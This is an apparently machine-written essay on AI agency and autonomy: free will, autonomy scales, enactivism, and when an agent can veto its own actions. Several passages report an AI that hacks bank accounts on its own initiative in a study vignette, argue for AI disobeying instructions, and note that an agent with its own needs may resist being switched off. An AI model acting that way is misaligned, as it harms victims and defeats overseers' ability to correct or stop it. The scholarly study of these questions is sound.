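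List takes his method from Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting what a system will do from the beliefs and goals it ought to have. For Dennett, anything we can usefully predict in this way is, by definition, an intentional system. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, as a driving licence is evidence that its owner can drive. In the terms used for other criteria, explanatory success is a marker of the capacity that the three conditions define.

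In the draft of the same paper that List (2024) circulated, viewing the system as an agent with alternatives and control had to be "explanatorily indispensable". The later version requires only good explanatory reasons for this view. Many more machines could meet the weaker standard, since an explanation can be the best one we have without being the only one that works.

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argued in 2025 that some language-model agents pass even the stricter test. According to his paper's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, the "best (and only viable)" explanation of their behaviour is that they have goals, alternatives and intentions that guide what they do. He calls this functional free will and distinguishes it from physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of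 cause and effect. List rejects the distinction because it makes functional free will sound second-rate. He aims only to supply a framework and does not claim that any current system has free will.

One of Martela's two examples is Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players explore, gather materials and build things. Its developers, quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, describe three components. The first sets tasks that keep Voyager exploring as widely as possible. The second is a growing library of "skills", pieces of code that Voyager has written and can reuse. The third sends error messages and feedback from the game back to the model, which checks its work and improves the code. The developers call Voyager embodied, but its body exists only in the game, so it is disembodied by the definitions used here.

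Martela's other example is the "Spitenik", a hypothetical assassin drone that he assumes has the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft.

His argument relies heavily on memory and planning. Developers can combine a language model with units for memory, planning and execution to get an agent that sets itself goals, breaks them into plans and adjusts its tactics to what happens. Suppose Voyager sets out to make an iron pickaxe, finds that it has no iron, and goes mining with a digging skill it learned earlier. An observer who knows about the pickaxe can predict the trip to the mine much more easily than one who sees only the latest message sent to the model, because the reason for the trip lies in an earlier plan and a stored skill.

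Voyager is a good candidate for having goals, but goals are probably not the only viable explanation of its behavior. Its developers chose exploration as its overall aim, and they can explain why it keeps exploring by pointing to the component that sets new tasks. The Spitenik, a fictional drone, is even weaker evidence. It can clarify what Martela means, but it does whatever its inventor says it does, so it can't show that real machines meet the conditions.

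van Lier and Muñoz-Gil set the threshold for an artificial agent by what shapes its conduct. Their account bears on whether the things a system does are authentically its own. An agent's actions and goals must always depend on its accessible history, its adaptive repertoire (the things it can do and can learn to do) and its external environment. Its actions and goals must also change these factors in turn. Voyager's library fits this pattern, since Voyager adds to it by acting and then acts differently because of it. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh would have almost no history of its own to draw on. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but that some of their features pointed in that direction.

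### A useful explanation and a real capacity

Critics object that a description can be useful without being true. Sailors can navigate by assuming that the stars turn around the Earth. Likewise, people may find it easiest to predict a machine by imagining that it has goals and choices, even if it has neither.

The objection is most serious where List appeals to complexity. He suggests that we could ascribe free will to an AI system if it were too complex for any other explanation to be practical. But what is practical depends on who is explaining. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who can predict a chess program's moves by following its electronics. If complexity were enough for free will, an unchanged machine could lose it when engineers built better tools for examining the machine. List can reply that the machine would still have free will and the engineers would merely have lost some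 evidence of it. But then that evidence was poor from the start, because it came from the engineers' ignorance.

Causal control gives him a stronger reply. Even the Martians, if they followed only the electronics, would miss that the machine would have made the same move in thousands of slightly different electronic states, as long as its goal was the same. This fact doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. An experimenter can look for it by changing the goal while keeping the task fixed and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If it does, that would be better evidence of causal control than any amount of successful prediction.

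Researchers can also examine a system's internal workings. List cites a 2023 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark found single units in language models that reliably encoded places and dates. The models' representations of space and time held up when the researchers varied the wording of the prompt. This counts against the claim that language models only imitate the statistics of text, since some of what a model stores works like a map. But a map is at most a belief about where things are, not a goal, so the finding provides little evidence about whether the models choose anything.

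*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that List conflates functional autonomy with the kind of free will that makes an agent responsible, which it says requires the ability to revise one's ultimate ends in light of one's values. It warns that companies could otherwise escape blame for harm by pointing to their systems' agency. List agrees that his conditions are not enough for responsibility, which he thinks also requires moral understanding. Great apes, for example, plausibly have free will in his sense but are not put on trial. The dispute is therefore partly about which capacity to call "free will", though List invites it by using courtroom examples.

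Martela said in the university's announcement that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent. He was more careful in an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*. If a dog attacks a child, we blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner is still responsible, and he thinks the same is true of a drone and its developer.

### Chance, omission and human freedom

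Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. These are not the alternatives that freedom requires, as Calì explains in *Free will and algorithms*. He imagines Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played the world chess champion, programmed to make one random move after every twelve exact ones. The thirteenth move would be no freer than the others, because a random criterion would have produced it. A free mistake would be more like that of a champion who deliberately plays badly to let a promising youngster win.

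Functionalists can accept this. List's alternatives do not come from randomness, and McCarthy's devices have alternatives without any randomness. Randomness is also compatible with control, provided that it makes little difference to what the agent does. Suppose that in repeated runs of the backup test from Hooker's case, the software agent refuses to delete the folder in 97 of 100 runs when there is no other copy, and in two of 100 when there is one. The random choice of words changes the agent's phrasing, but the missing copy explains almost all of the refusals.

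Calì also thinks that machines cannot deliberately refrain from acting. He argues that a person can decide to do nothing, whereas a machine that fails to move on to its next state has, from an engineer's point of view, crashed. But a programmer can make doing nothing one of the options, and a program that selects it moves on to its next state without crashing. The empty policy of Sanchis's travelling agent is such an option. Whether a program selects it for a reason depends on how the program chooses among its options.

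His broader claim is that engineers cannot reproduce human freedom in a machine because nobody knows what it is. He limits this claim to an "ambitious" free will that is distinctively human, and accepts that engineers might reproduce a modest freedom compatible with determinism. He also concedes that a sophisticated AI might have freedom if we came to understand it. But his argument proves less than he wants. Parents produce free beings without a theory of freedom, and developers train neural networks that acquire abilities nobody knows how to write down. We may fail to build freedom on purpose if we don't know what it is, but we still can't be sure that no machine will have it.

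A later paper, *The cognitive capacity of free will* (Calì, 2023), names three ways in which a machine's action differs from a person's. The machine is not aware of what it is doing, does not decide which activities to perform, and cannot explain why it took a particular course. The last two do not fit present agents well. Voyager selects its own tasks within the game, and language models readily explain themselves, though their explanations may be false. The remaining difference is awareness, which the functional view deliberately sets aside.

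### Consciousness and feeling

List holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. In principle, a being could choose and control its actions without experiencing anything, and another could have experiences without being able to act. He grants that people and other complex animals have both free will and consciousness. He prefers "thin" definitions, which leave it to further argument whether the two must go together.

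Ordinary people seem to disagree with him. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2015 study by Shepherd in which people ascribed free will to a robot only if they presumed that it was conscious. In 2019, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall examined which kinds of experience matter most. They described humanoid robots to people and asked whether the robots had free will and were responsible for what they did, which sensations and emotions they could have, and how well they could reason. Emotions such as guilt, pride and regret mediated the judgements of free will, which suggests that people who thought a robot was conscious called it free largely because they thought it could have these feelings.

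A functionalist can reply that these studies measure what people believe about robots, and people can be wrong about what freedom requires. Participants may also have been thinking about responsibility when they answered. Guilt and regret are feelings about what one has done, and we naturally expect them of anyone we are prepared to blame. In the surveys by Gray, Gray and Wegner, however, blame was more closely related to perceived Agency than to perceived Experience.

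But the results do suggest that the functional view may leave out caring about outcomes, since someone who regrets a decision cares how it turned out. List defines a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, and a machine can have such a representation without caring whether it achieves that state. This makes no difference to explaining and predicting what the machine does, which is all List claims for his kind of free will. It might matter a great deal to whether the machine governs itself for its own sake, and the surveys can't settle that.

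### The two machines

On the functional view, it matters whether a choice best explains why the software agent or the warehouse robot halted, but not whether the machine has a body. If a random draw stopped the software agent, the agent's goals made no difference, so it had no causal control over the halt.

An agent that halts because a programmer's rule forbids deleting recently changed files has veto control in the functional sense, but it does worse on List's conditions for free will. The rule explains the halt completely, as the mechanism explains the thermostat, and talk of choice adds nothing. The agent might still have free will in the rest of its work, for example in deciding which folders to examine, because List applies his conditions to particular stretches of activity. He compares a system that acts only when prompted to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant.

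The strongest case is an agent that halts because it compares the deletion with its other goals, such as keeping the only copy of the accounts safe. It could send the command, look for space elsewhere or ask the owner. If the agent no longer halts when someone removes the goal of protecting the accounts, that goal caused the halt. The same would be true of a robot that kept its load in the air because lowering it would block an aisle it had to keep clear.

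By McCarthy's definition, the robot has more choices than the software agent once its action is under way, because it can still stop, but it may not know about them. A robot that follows a fixed path to the shelf could stop halfway without representing this as a possibility, while a software agent that lists its options before each command knows more about its few choices. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account adds another difference if the software agent keeps a record of its work. If the agent stops because it once deleted a similar folder and had to restore it, its own history is part of the reason it stops.

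## Independence from human operators as a rival measure

Engineers and regulators often set these criteria aside and judge autonomy by how much a system does without people, because that determines whether anyone will be there to catch its mistakes. They can also measure this without a theory of mind. Two inspectors may disagree about whether a software agent has desires and still agree that it deleted 30 folders and asked its user about two of them.

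*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on language-model agents for scientific research, gives a formula for one such measure, the mandatory human-intervention rate:

*R* = *G* / *N*.

*N* is the number of consequential decisions in a job, and *G* is the number of points at which the agent needs a person's approval to continue. An agent that makes 40 consequential decisions and needs approval for six has a rate, *G*/*N*, of 0.15. Calculating the rate doesn't require knowing the agent's beliefs or goals, but someone still has to judge which decisions are consequential. If the inspectors remove 20 routine decisions from the count, the rate doubles to 0.3, although the agent works as before.

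### Five roles for the user

Engineers have ranked machines by human involvement for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own AI agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. For language-model agents it adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang set out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Each level corresponds to a role for the user. Applied to the agent that frees space on a company's server, they would look like this:

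| Level | User's role | What the server agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggest folders on request and delete only those the user tells it to |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the work with the user, who can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Plan and do most of the work, but ask the user which files matter |
| 4 | Approver | Work alone until it gets stuck or reaches a deletion that needs approval |
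| 5 | Observer | Do the whole job while the user can only read its log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues keep the model, its tools and its computer the same at all five levels of autonomy. They want to show that developers choose an agent's level, which does not simply follow from what the agent can do. Even a very capable agent stays at a low level if its developers make it consult the user before every action.

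They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention (loosely, whatever prompts an action) and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that asks for feedback before using them has more agency and less autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) builds on this distinction. Requiring a user to approve a deletion reduces the agent's autonomy, but whether anyone can undo the deletion depends on the action itself.

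Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks without help. If it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. If not, a user starts to help, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and then more actively, until the agent reaches the required success rate. An outside body could use the results to certify the highest level at which the agent may operate.

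But this test partly measures skill. An agent may fail to complete a task alone because its developers made it wait for approval or because it is bad at the task, and the test could assign it the same level in either case. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate.

### Scales based on the system

Other researchers rank the system rather than the user. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of definitions and tests, compares several of their scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation, runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that does every task without oversight. Morris and colleagues rank systems by the AI's role, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Their "consultant" is an AI that gives substantial help when a person calls on it, whereas in the five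 levels described above, the user is the consultant.

These scales can give different results when a system improves. Suppose the server agent learns to handle every kind of file but still has to ask before each deletion. It may move up a scale based on the tasks it can do, while its user remains an approver. Morris and colleagues expect autonomy to rise with capability, but Feng and colleagues think developers can prevent this.

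The OECD ranks systems by when a person can intervene. At the lowest of its four levels, the system only makes recommendations. At the second it acts if a person approves, at the third it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth it acts with no human involvement. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead ranks agents by how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept for them. On that scale, a company could lower an agent's level by changing its own policy, without changing the agent's program.

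### Retained authority

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* makes autonomy depend on authority rather than involvement, because a person can be in charge of a job without taking part in any step of it. Its author, João Dias Ferreira, calls an agent delegated if it has a "mandate", an authorisation that its principal can withdraw, and autonomous if it has none. A self-driving car is therefore delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives by itself. A coding agent working for a developer is also delegated, but an agent that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous.

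Ferreira does not count an owner's power to shut an agent down as a mandate, so an autonomous agent can still have an owner. The distinction between ownership and mandate helps to settle who is responsible for an agent's behaviour. The principal is responsible while a mandate is in force, and the current owner is responsible otherwise.

An agent's place on the five levels does not determine whether it is autonomous by Ferreira's definition. An agent that writes a whole report without help is at level 5, but it is delegated if the person who asked for the report can still withdraw the request. If a company built an agent that consults people at every step, and then gave up all authority over it, the agent would be autonomous by this definition but would rank low for independence.

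Freedom from a principal also differs from self-government. A solicitor has a mandate in this sense, because she acts for a client who can dismiss her at any time, but she still governs herself. The game-playing agent has no principal, yet it may never be able to question the goal of winning. Ferreira's definition also allows an agent to become autonomous without changing. If the company withdraws the server agent's mandate but forgets to turn it off, the agent becomes autonomous.

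### Stopping to ask

Suppose the server agent stops before deleting a folder because it may hold the only backup of some files, and then asks its user what to do. Stopping counts towards autonomy if veto control is the criterion. But asking the user counts against autonomy on the five levels, so an agent that deleted the folder without hesitation would score higher on them.

The conflict arises because the agent asked a question, not because it halted. It could have halted, searched for another copy, found none and looked for space elsewhere. It would then have exercised the same veto without involving anyone else, and its level of independence would not have fallen.

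Someone who defends veto control and an engineer who uses the five levels can agree on everything that happened in this case, namely that the agent stopped itself and the user made the final decision. They disagree about whether the agent was autonomous only because the first uses "autonomy" for a capacity of the agent and the second uses it for the absence of the user. Calling the second "operational independence" resolves their disagreement in this case.

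Even engineers' own measures differ in how they count questions that an agent chooses to ask. The mandatory human-intervention rate counts only the points at which approval is compulsory, so these questions don't change it. *Defining AI Agents* describes another rate, which counts how often a supervisor has to step in to approve, reverse or correct something, and this rate could rise with every question.

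Mirsky's (2025) scale of agency ranks an agent higher if it can recognise when to hand over control. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, the paper that introduces the scale, argues that AI teammates should sometimes depart from their instructions when following them would be unsafe or counterproductive. According to the summary in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task by itself, and an agent at level 3 can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and pass control to a person. *Agents of Chaos* places its own test agents at level 2, because they could send email and manage files but could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners.

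How often an agent asks for help is also a poor guide to self-government unless we know why it asks. A junior doctor who calls a senior colleague about one puzzling scan is using her judgement. If she calls about every scan, she may have no confidence in her judgement, or the hospital may require her to call.

A practical disagreement remains about which measure should govern which decision. Under the TrustX framework, agents at higher levels require stricter controls, and it makes sense to watch an agent more closely if it deletes files without asking. But a company could lower its agent's level by adding an approval prompt before every deletion. Feng and colleagues warn that users may stop paying attention and approve whatever appears. They also point out that an agent that needs one simple approval for a dangerous action may be about as risky as one that needs none.

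With a compulsory prompt in place, developers also cannot tell whether the agent would hold back by itself. To find out, they would have to remove the prompt on a test server.

### Whom people hold responsible

Experiments on blame can also vary autonomy in more than one sense. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user called Henry Brown. For the second of their five studies they recruited 159 people, though the group sizes they report add up to 162. Each person read one of three versions:

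- **Low agency:** Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank.
- **Medium agency:** Brown asks it to make money quickly, and the AI decides to hack the bank.
- **High agency:** Brown only mentions that he wants money for a political campaign. The AI decides to seek influence, concludes that it needs money and hacks the bank.

Participants then rated the AI and Brown from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome. The average ratings, rounded, were:

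| Rating | Low agency | Medium agency | High agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause: AI | 62 | 80 | 78 |
| Cause: Brown | 82 | 51 | 48 |
| Blame: AI | 47 | 74 | 73 |
| Blame: Brown | 87 | 50 | 49 |
| Foresight: AI | 52 | 69 | 69 |
| Foresight: Brown | 81 | 42 | 41 |

Participants rated Brown higher than the AI when he had ordered the hack, and rated the AI higher when it had chosen the hack itself. These differences were all statistically significant. But the medium and high versions produced almost identical results. Participants seem to have cared whether the AI chose the means, but not whether it also chose the goal.

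Carro and Lagnado say they varied self-directedness, meaning freedom from outside control and the ability to generate one's own goals and means. This is closer to self-government than to operational independence. In all three versions the AI carries out the hack alone, with nobody supervising it or approving its steps, so the study doesn't show that people blame a machine more when it is supervised less. It doesn't test full self-government either, since nothing in the stories indicates whether the AI could stop itself or endorsed its goals.

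The low-agency version also differs from the others by calling Brown malicious and giving him a criminal plan, which alone could explain his high ratings. The AI's lower ratings in that version are better evidence that autonomy has an effect. But participants rated Brown and the AI together, and may have judged the AI less harshly because he was so plainly guilty.

Another of the studies reversed the roles. When an AI told a human to hack the bank and the human did it, participants rated the human above 80 on average as a cause and the AI below 60. So people saw the human as the main cause whether he gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human is freer than an AI to depart from instructions. They did not measure this directly, but if they are right, participants were judging something like the ability to refuse, which counting human approvals does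 not measure.

A further study added a developer who had either ignored the results of safety tests or failed to run them. Participants considered the developer an important cause. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user as a cause, particularly when he had asked only for money. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, so they still saw it as an important cause while also holding people responsible.

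### The unattended machine

Philosophers who prefer human capacities as the measure can reply that independence alone does not distinguish an agent that governs itself from a machine that people have left running. The calculator agent in the background, for example, has high autonomy on the five levels because nobody attends to it, but it has no more control over what it does than a street lamp that comes on at dusk.

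Feng and colleagues measure agency separately from autonomy, and could answer that the calculator agent has very little agency. But on their account an agent gains agency when it gains tools. A web browser and access to the company's files would let the calculator agent do much more, without enabling it to question what it was doing or call it off. An agent could therefore score highly for both agency and autonomy without governing itself. They place Voyager, the Minecraft agent, at level 5 because nobody helps it play, which leaves open whether it has goals of its own.

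Ferreira gives a better answer by requiring a system to qualify as an agent before it can be an autonomous one. It must have standing intentions and be able to perceive its situation, appraise what matters, choose its behaviour within constraints, and revise all of this in response to feedback. A street lamp that nobody held a mandate over would fail these conditions, so it would not be autonomous. An agent can also choose to ask, wait or do nothing, and Ferreira distinguishes choosing to do nothing from never having had occasion to act. This solves the problem of the unattended machine, but only by reintroducing capacities much like those the other criteria require.

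Engineers can also reply that they don't need to distinguish self-governing machines from unattended ones. An unattended crane can crush someone whether or not it governs itself, and an inspector needs to know that nobody is watching it. This is a good reason to use the levels for oversight. But when nobody is watching, any restraint has to come from the machine. Suppose two level 5 agents were deleting files to free space on a server last night, and neither deleted the backup folder. One checked and found no other copy. The other works alphabetically and had freed enough space before it reached that folder. Neither needed human help, but only the first is likely to spare the folder when the server fills up again.

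## Whether an agent needs a body to restrain itself

An agent that checks a folder, finds a company's only backup of some files and leaves it alone seems to have restrained itself. Enactivists would doubt this, because losing the backup would be bad for the company but would not matter to the agent. Enactivism is an approach in cognitive science that explains minds by the activity through which living things keep themselves alive. Enactivists hold that an agent governs itself only if it produces and maintains itself and could cease to exist.

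The enactive criterion requires a body that the agent must keep in existence, as an animal must. A robot that only senses and moves, such as a warehouse robot, does not have to do this, so it fails the criterion just as a program does.

### Systems that keep themselves in existence

Froese and colleagues distinguish behavioural autonomy from constitutive autonomy, which is the property enactivists look for. A system has behavioural autonomy if it copes stably and flexibly with its surroundings, even if a designer decided what it is and what it is for. A cleaning robot that finds its way around moved furniture has some behavioural autonomy. A system has constitutive autonomy if its own activity holds it together. A living cell builds the membrane that encloses it, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals the cell needs to build more membrane. A factory builds the robot and a mechanic repairs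 it, so the robot would go on existing even if it never cleaned a floor.

In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) turn this idea into a definition. An autonomous system consists of processes that each depend on others in the system and are precarious, meaning that each would run down without the others. A robot that drives back to its charger looks after itself to some extent, but it does not meet these conditions. Its motors and circuits do not decay when its battery runs flat, so someone can recharge it later, whereas an animal that starves to death does decay, and feeding it cannot revive it.

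The definition covers more than living things. Di Paolo and Iizuka say that some cycles of chemical reactions sustain themselves in this way, although they do not think such a cycle can act. They accept that the definition may need refining. Enactivists disagree about whether constitutive autonomy comes in degrees. The biologist Francisco Varela, who helped develop the idea, wrote in 1979 that a system either produces itself or does not. The philosopher Mark Bickhard thought that autonomy depends on how a system contributes to its own persistence and so comes in degrees. On his view, the recharging robot might have a little. Froese and colleagues treat behavioural and constitutive autonomy as two dimensions, so a machine can have a lot of one and none of the other.

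### Something to lose

A self-maintaining system has a stake in what happens to it. Sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else wants from it. In 2009, Froese and Tom Ziemke proposed that designers of artificial agents should aim for autonomy in the constitutive sense and for adaptivity, the ability to respond to worsening conditions before they become fatal. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), which builds on their proposal, argues that an agent with both properties would have its own point of view, from which its actions could succeed or fail.

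In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) uses "self-concern" to mean a system's tendency to bring about the conditions for its own continued existence. He imagines a machine that does its designers' task well, recognising threatening dogs 99 percent of the time, but has no task of its own and does nothing to avoid being damaged by a dog.

We can extend this argument to restraint. An agent restrains itself if it holds back because continuing would be worse by its own standards. If only a system that can perish has such standards, then a machine that nothing can harm has no reason of its own to hold back. When it halts, it protects its owner's interests, as a fuse does.

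The enactivist argument is weakest where it links standards to survival. People often restrain themselves for reasons unrelated to survival, and sometimes for reasons that conflict with it. A hunger striker, for example, resists the urge to eat even though eating would keep her alive. An enactivist can reply that she could not care about her cause if she were not a living being with needs. That may be true, but it would make survival only a precondition for having standards, not the standard she applies. Something other than biological survival might play the same role.

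Sims thinks that a machine may need processes that work like those of living things to have self-concern, but that it need not age or reproduce. He argues that living things need at least three features for self-concern. They control the energy they take in and use, their bodies give them information about themselves and their surroundings at the same time, and their parts share a common fate. Present robots have little of the third feature. The cells of a hand die when the person dies, but a mechanic can move an arm from a broken robot to another.

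### Habits in place of metabolism

Engineers have found it difficult to build a machine that makes its own parts. *The Problem of Meaning* therefore takes up Di Paolo's suggestion that they could build robots that form habits. A habit can sustain itself and be at risk of ending without producing any physical parts. For example, when someone makes and drinks coffee every morning, her brain, movements and kitchen stay organised around it, which makes it easy to do the same the next day. If she stopped for long enough, the habit would fade.

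A robot with a set of such habits would have sensorimotor autonomy, meaning its patterns of sensing and moving would sustain themselves. The robot could then judge situations by whether they helped keep those patterns going. For example, a robot that habitually patrolled a corridor would have its own reason not to block it with a box.

The paper suggests modelling such a robot with the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how systems preserve their organisation. Free energy measures the mismatch between what a system expects to sense and what it does sense. "Expects" has an unusual meaning here, because it covers what the system needs. An animal in this sense expects to be fed, so hunger is a mismatch that it can reduce by eating. To choose between courses of action, the agent compares their expected free energy *G*, which in simplified form is

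*G* = −(instrumental value + epistemic value).

An action has more instrumental value the better its likely result matches what the agent prefers, and more epistemic value the more the agent is likely to learn from it. Suppose the patrolling robot finds a door shut, and pushing it has an instrumental value of 3 and an epistemic value of 0, so *G* is −3. If looking for another route has a value of 2 for each, *G* is −4, and the robot looks for another route because −4 is lower. Tschantz and colleagues (2020) simulated a bacterium that learned in this way to swim towards food.

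Minimising free energy cannot be enough for agency, because two pendulums hanging from the same beam do it as they fall into step. The paper replies that agents, unlike pendulums, can compare future courses of action. Critics object that the mathematics applies only when a system and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically, but an agent has to regulate its surroundings more than they regulate it. They also argue that an agent's past changes how it develops, while a system that keeps returning to the same steady state does not retain its history. The paper answers that a system could retain its history by returning near such states without settling in any of them, but acknowledges that nobody seems to have built a formal model of this. In most existing models, the designer lists the available actions in advance.

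Even if such a robot worked, its habits would be a doubtful standard for restraint. *The Problem of Meaning* itself gives smoking as an example of a self-sustaining habit that can harm the organism. Frankfurt's unwilling addict also has a self-sustaining habit, and self-control for him would mean breaking it. Habits could give a robot something of its own to lose without enabling it to judge which habits are worth keeping.

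Di Paolo and Iizuka explain why an agent must be able to stop. Normally, an activity with a goal ends when the agent succeeds, gives up or finds that it cannot succeed. If the activity does not end, it is compulsive, like a moth's attraction to a candle flame. They also warn against treating autonomy as one more function that a designer can add. They discuss a simulated agent that could give itself instructions, and use its fragility to argue that autonomy depends on the organisation of the whole system. In a second model, changes in an agent's neural connections helped to keep its activity within limits, and the agent developed preferences. They do not claim that either agent was close to being autonomous.

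### Language models

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply three enactive conditions to language models and conclude that they are not autonomous agents. An agent must be the product of its own activity, but a deployed model can usually write a million answers without changing its parameters. An agent must also generate its own norms or goals, which they think a model does not do. Finally, an agent must start and sustain its interaction with its surroundings, a condition that a model meets only in part. A model can take part in a purposeful activity without having a purpose of its own, and they compare it to a talking library.

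These conditions are harder to apply to a model that runs in a loop. After one request, the server agent may take hundreds of steps, each responding to the result of the last, so it sustains the interaction even though it did not begin it. If it keeps notes, its activity also affects what it does later. But it does not produce itself, since the company could erase the notes overnight and the agent would start work as usual in the morning.

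Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, rules out all such programs in principle. He argues that organisms can set their own goals because they make themselves, so they can act on their own behalf or refuse to act; an algorithm always acts on behalf of the people who gave it its goals, instructions and data. In his view, installing the algorithm in a robot would not help, because engineers design computers to keep software separate from hardware, whereas in an organism the two are closely integrated.

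The example of the solicitor shows that acting on someone else's behalf does not by itself rule out self-government. Jaeger could reply that the solicitor also has a life of her own, which her client did not give her. His case would then depend on the claim that only a self-producing system can have goals of its own.

He also argues that algorithms cannot handle common sense or ambiguity. Barandiaran and Almendros agree that language models lack autonomy, but they describe models that pass tests of common sense and explain jokes. Machines can evidently do well at such tasks without producing themselves, so their performance is poor evidence about constitutive autonomy.

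### Needs made of information

One could hold that an agent needs something at stake but not a living body. The neuroscientist Paul Verschure (2026), in *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, holds that an agent's sensors and effectors (the means by which it acts) can be physical or informational. Among other things, he requires an autonomous agent to have a drive that comes from its own needs. A need produces a deficit when something the agent must keep at a certain level, such as an animal's blood sugar, moves away from that level. A program could therefore have needs, but it qualifies as an agent only if "the deficit it regulates is its own."

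The server agent senses how much disk space is free and acts by deleting files. A shortage of space is a deficit, but it might not be the agent's. If a full disk would stop only the accounts software, the deficit is the company's. If the agent runs from the same disk and would also stop working, the deficit is at least partly its own.

Verschure adds that an agent fails this condition if it pursues a reward that someone else supplies. To check, we could give the server agent plenty of space but keep rewarding it for every deletion. If it still deletes files, it was working for the reward. A drive of its own should disappear when the deficit does and return when the deficit returns.

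It is harder to say what makes a deficit the agent's own. One answer is that the deficit threatens the agent's own functioning. This is better than requiring that nobody installed the need, because although designers would choose which levels a program has to maintain, animals don't choose the needs they inherit either. But if a crash stops the server agent from functioning, the company can restart it from an exact copy, and it is not clear that the agent has lost anything unless the crash destroys something the copy lacks.

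Real needs may give a machine its own reasons for restraint, but they could also make it more dangerous, because those reasons will not always lead it to stop when people want it to. Verschure points out that such an agent may treat being switched off as a threat and resist it. He proposes that whoever deploys the agent should build in a stop that it cannot unlearn or trade off against its needs.

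### From written command to deleted files

A veto does not require a movement, since people can also veto mental actions. Enactivists therefore cannot deny that software has a veto just because it moves nothing, though they can still object that people are alive and software is not. If software can veto its actions in the functional sense, we should be able to find the point after which it can no longer stop an action.

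In a simple design, the server agent's deletion has four stages:

1. The language model writes text a small piece at a time, first describing what it plans to do and then writing the command.
2. When the command is complete, the program that runs the loop reads it.
3. That program sends the command to the operating system.
4. The operating system deletes the folder and reports the result, which goes back to the model.

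The model can abandon a command during the first stage. Each piece of text depends on what the model has already written, so a half-written command can lead it to break off and write that it should look for another copy first. Once the command is complete, the model does nothing until the result comes back, so its own point of no return is the end of the command, even though nothing has happened to the folder yet. The agent as a whole reaches its point of no return at the third stage, when the command leaves the loop.

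Developers can have the program show the model its finished command before running it and ask whether to go ahead. If the model then withdraws the command, the agent has stopped its own action. If a separate safety program blocks the command instead, we have to decide whether that program is part of the agent or an outside authority, like an operating system that refuses permission.

Verschure treats selecting an action and releasing it as distinct events, and a finished command that the program has not yet sent is a clear example of an action selected but not released. Brass and Haggard had to trust that people in the scanner had really prepared the key presses they withheld, but a log of the server agent's text can show the command it withdrew. Researchers would still need to distinguish a command the agent was about to send from one it only mentioned while comparing its options.

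In the human experiments, stopping is a race because the go process keeps running while the person tries to stop. She has to begin stopping at least 130 to 200 ms before the movement would start. In the server agent's loop, the program can wait, so it could give the model an hour to reconsider, as long as nothing outside the loop required a quick decision.

People sometimes confuse cancelling an action with undoing it. If the server agent moves a folder to a recycle bin and later restores it, it has repaired the result but has not vetoed the deletion. A veto has to come before the action is complete, and what an agent can do afterwards depends on the action:

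| Action | Last chance for a veto | What the agent can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a folder to a recycle bin | Before the command leaves the loop | Restore the folder, until someone empties the bin |
| Deleting a folder permanently | Before the command leaves the loop | Copy the files back, if there is a backup |
| Sending an email | Before the mail system passes the message on | Send a correction, though the recipient may have read the email |
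| Lowering a load onto a shelf | While there is still enough distance to stop | Lift the load again, if nothing has broken |

Designers can move the point of no return for the first three actions. Some mail programs hold each outgoing message for a few seconds so the sender can cancel it. An operating system may take several minutes to delete a large folder, one file at a time. The server agent described here cannot recall its command, but a developer could let it interrupt the deletion and save the remaining files.

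A robot's arm has a limit that no change to its program can remove, because a moving mass takes time to stop. If the arm moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then slows down at a constant rate *a*, it needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*).

Suppose the arm reacts in 0.05 seconds and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. At 1 metre per second, it travels 5 centimetres before it starts to brake and 10 centimetres while braking. If it has to stop before the load touches an object on the shelf, its point of no return is 15 centimetres from that object. At 2 metres per second, the distance is 50 centimetres. A heavier load increases the distance if the brakes exert the same force.

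A body therefore affects when a veto must come, but so does a system's design. Neither is a reason to deny that software can have a veto.

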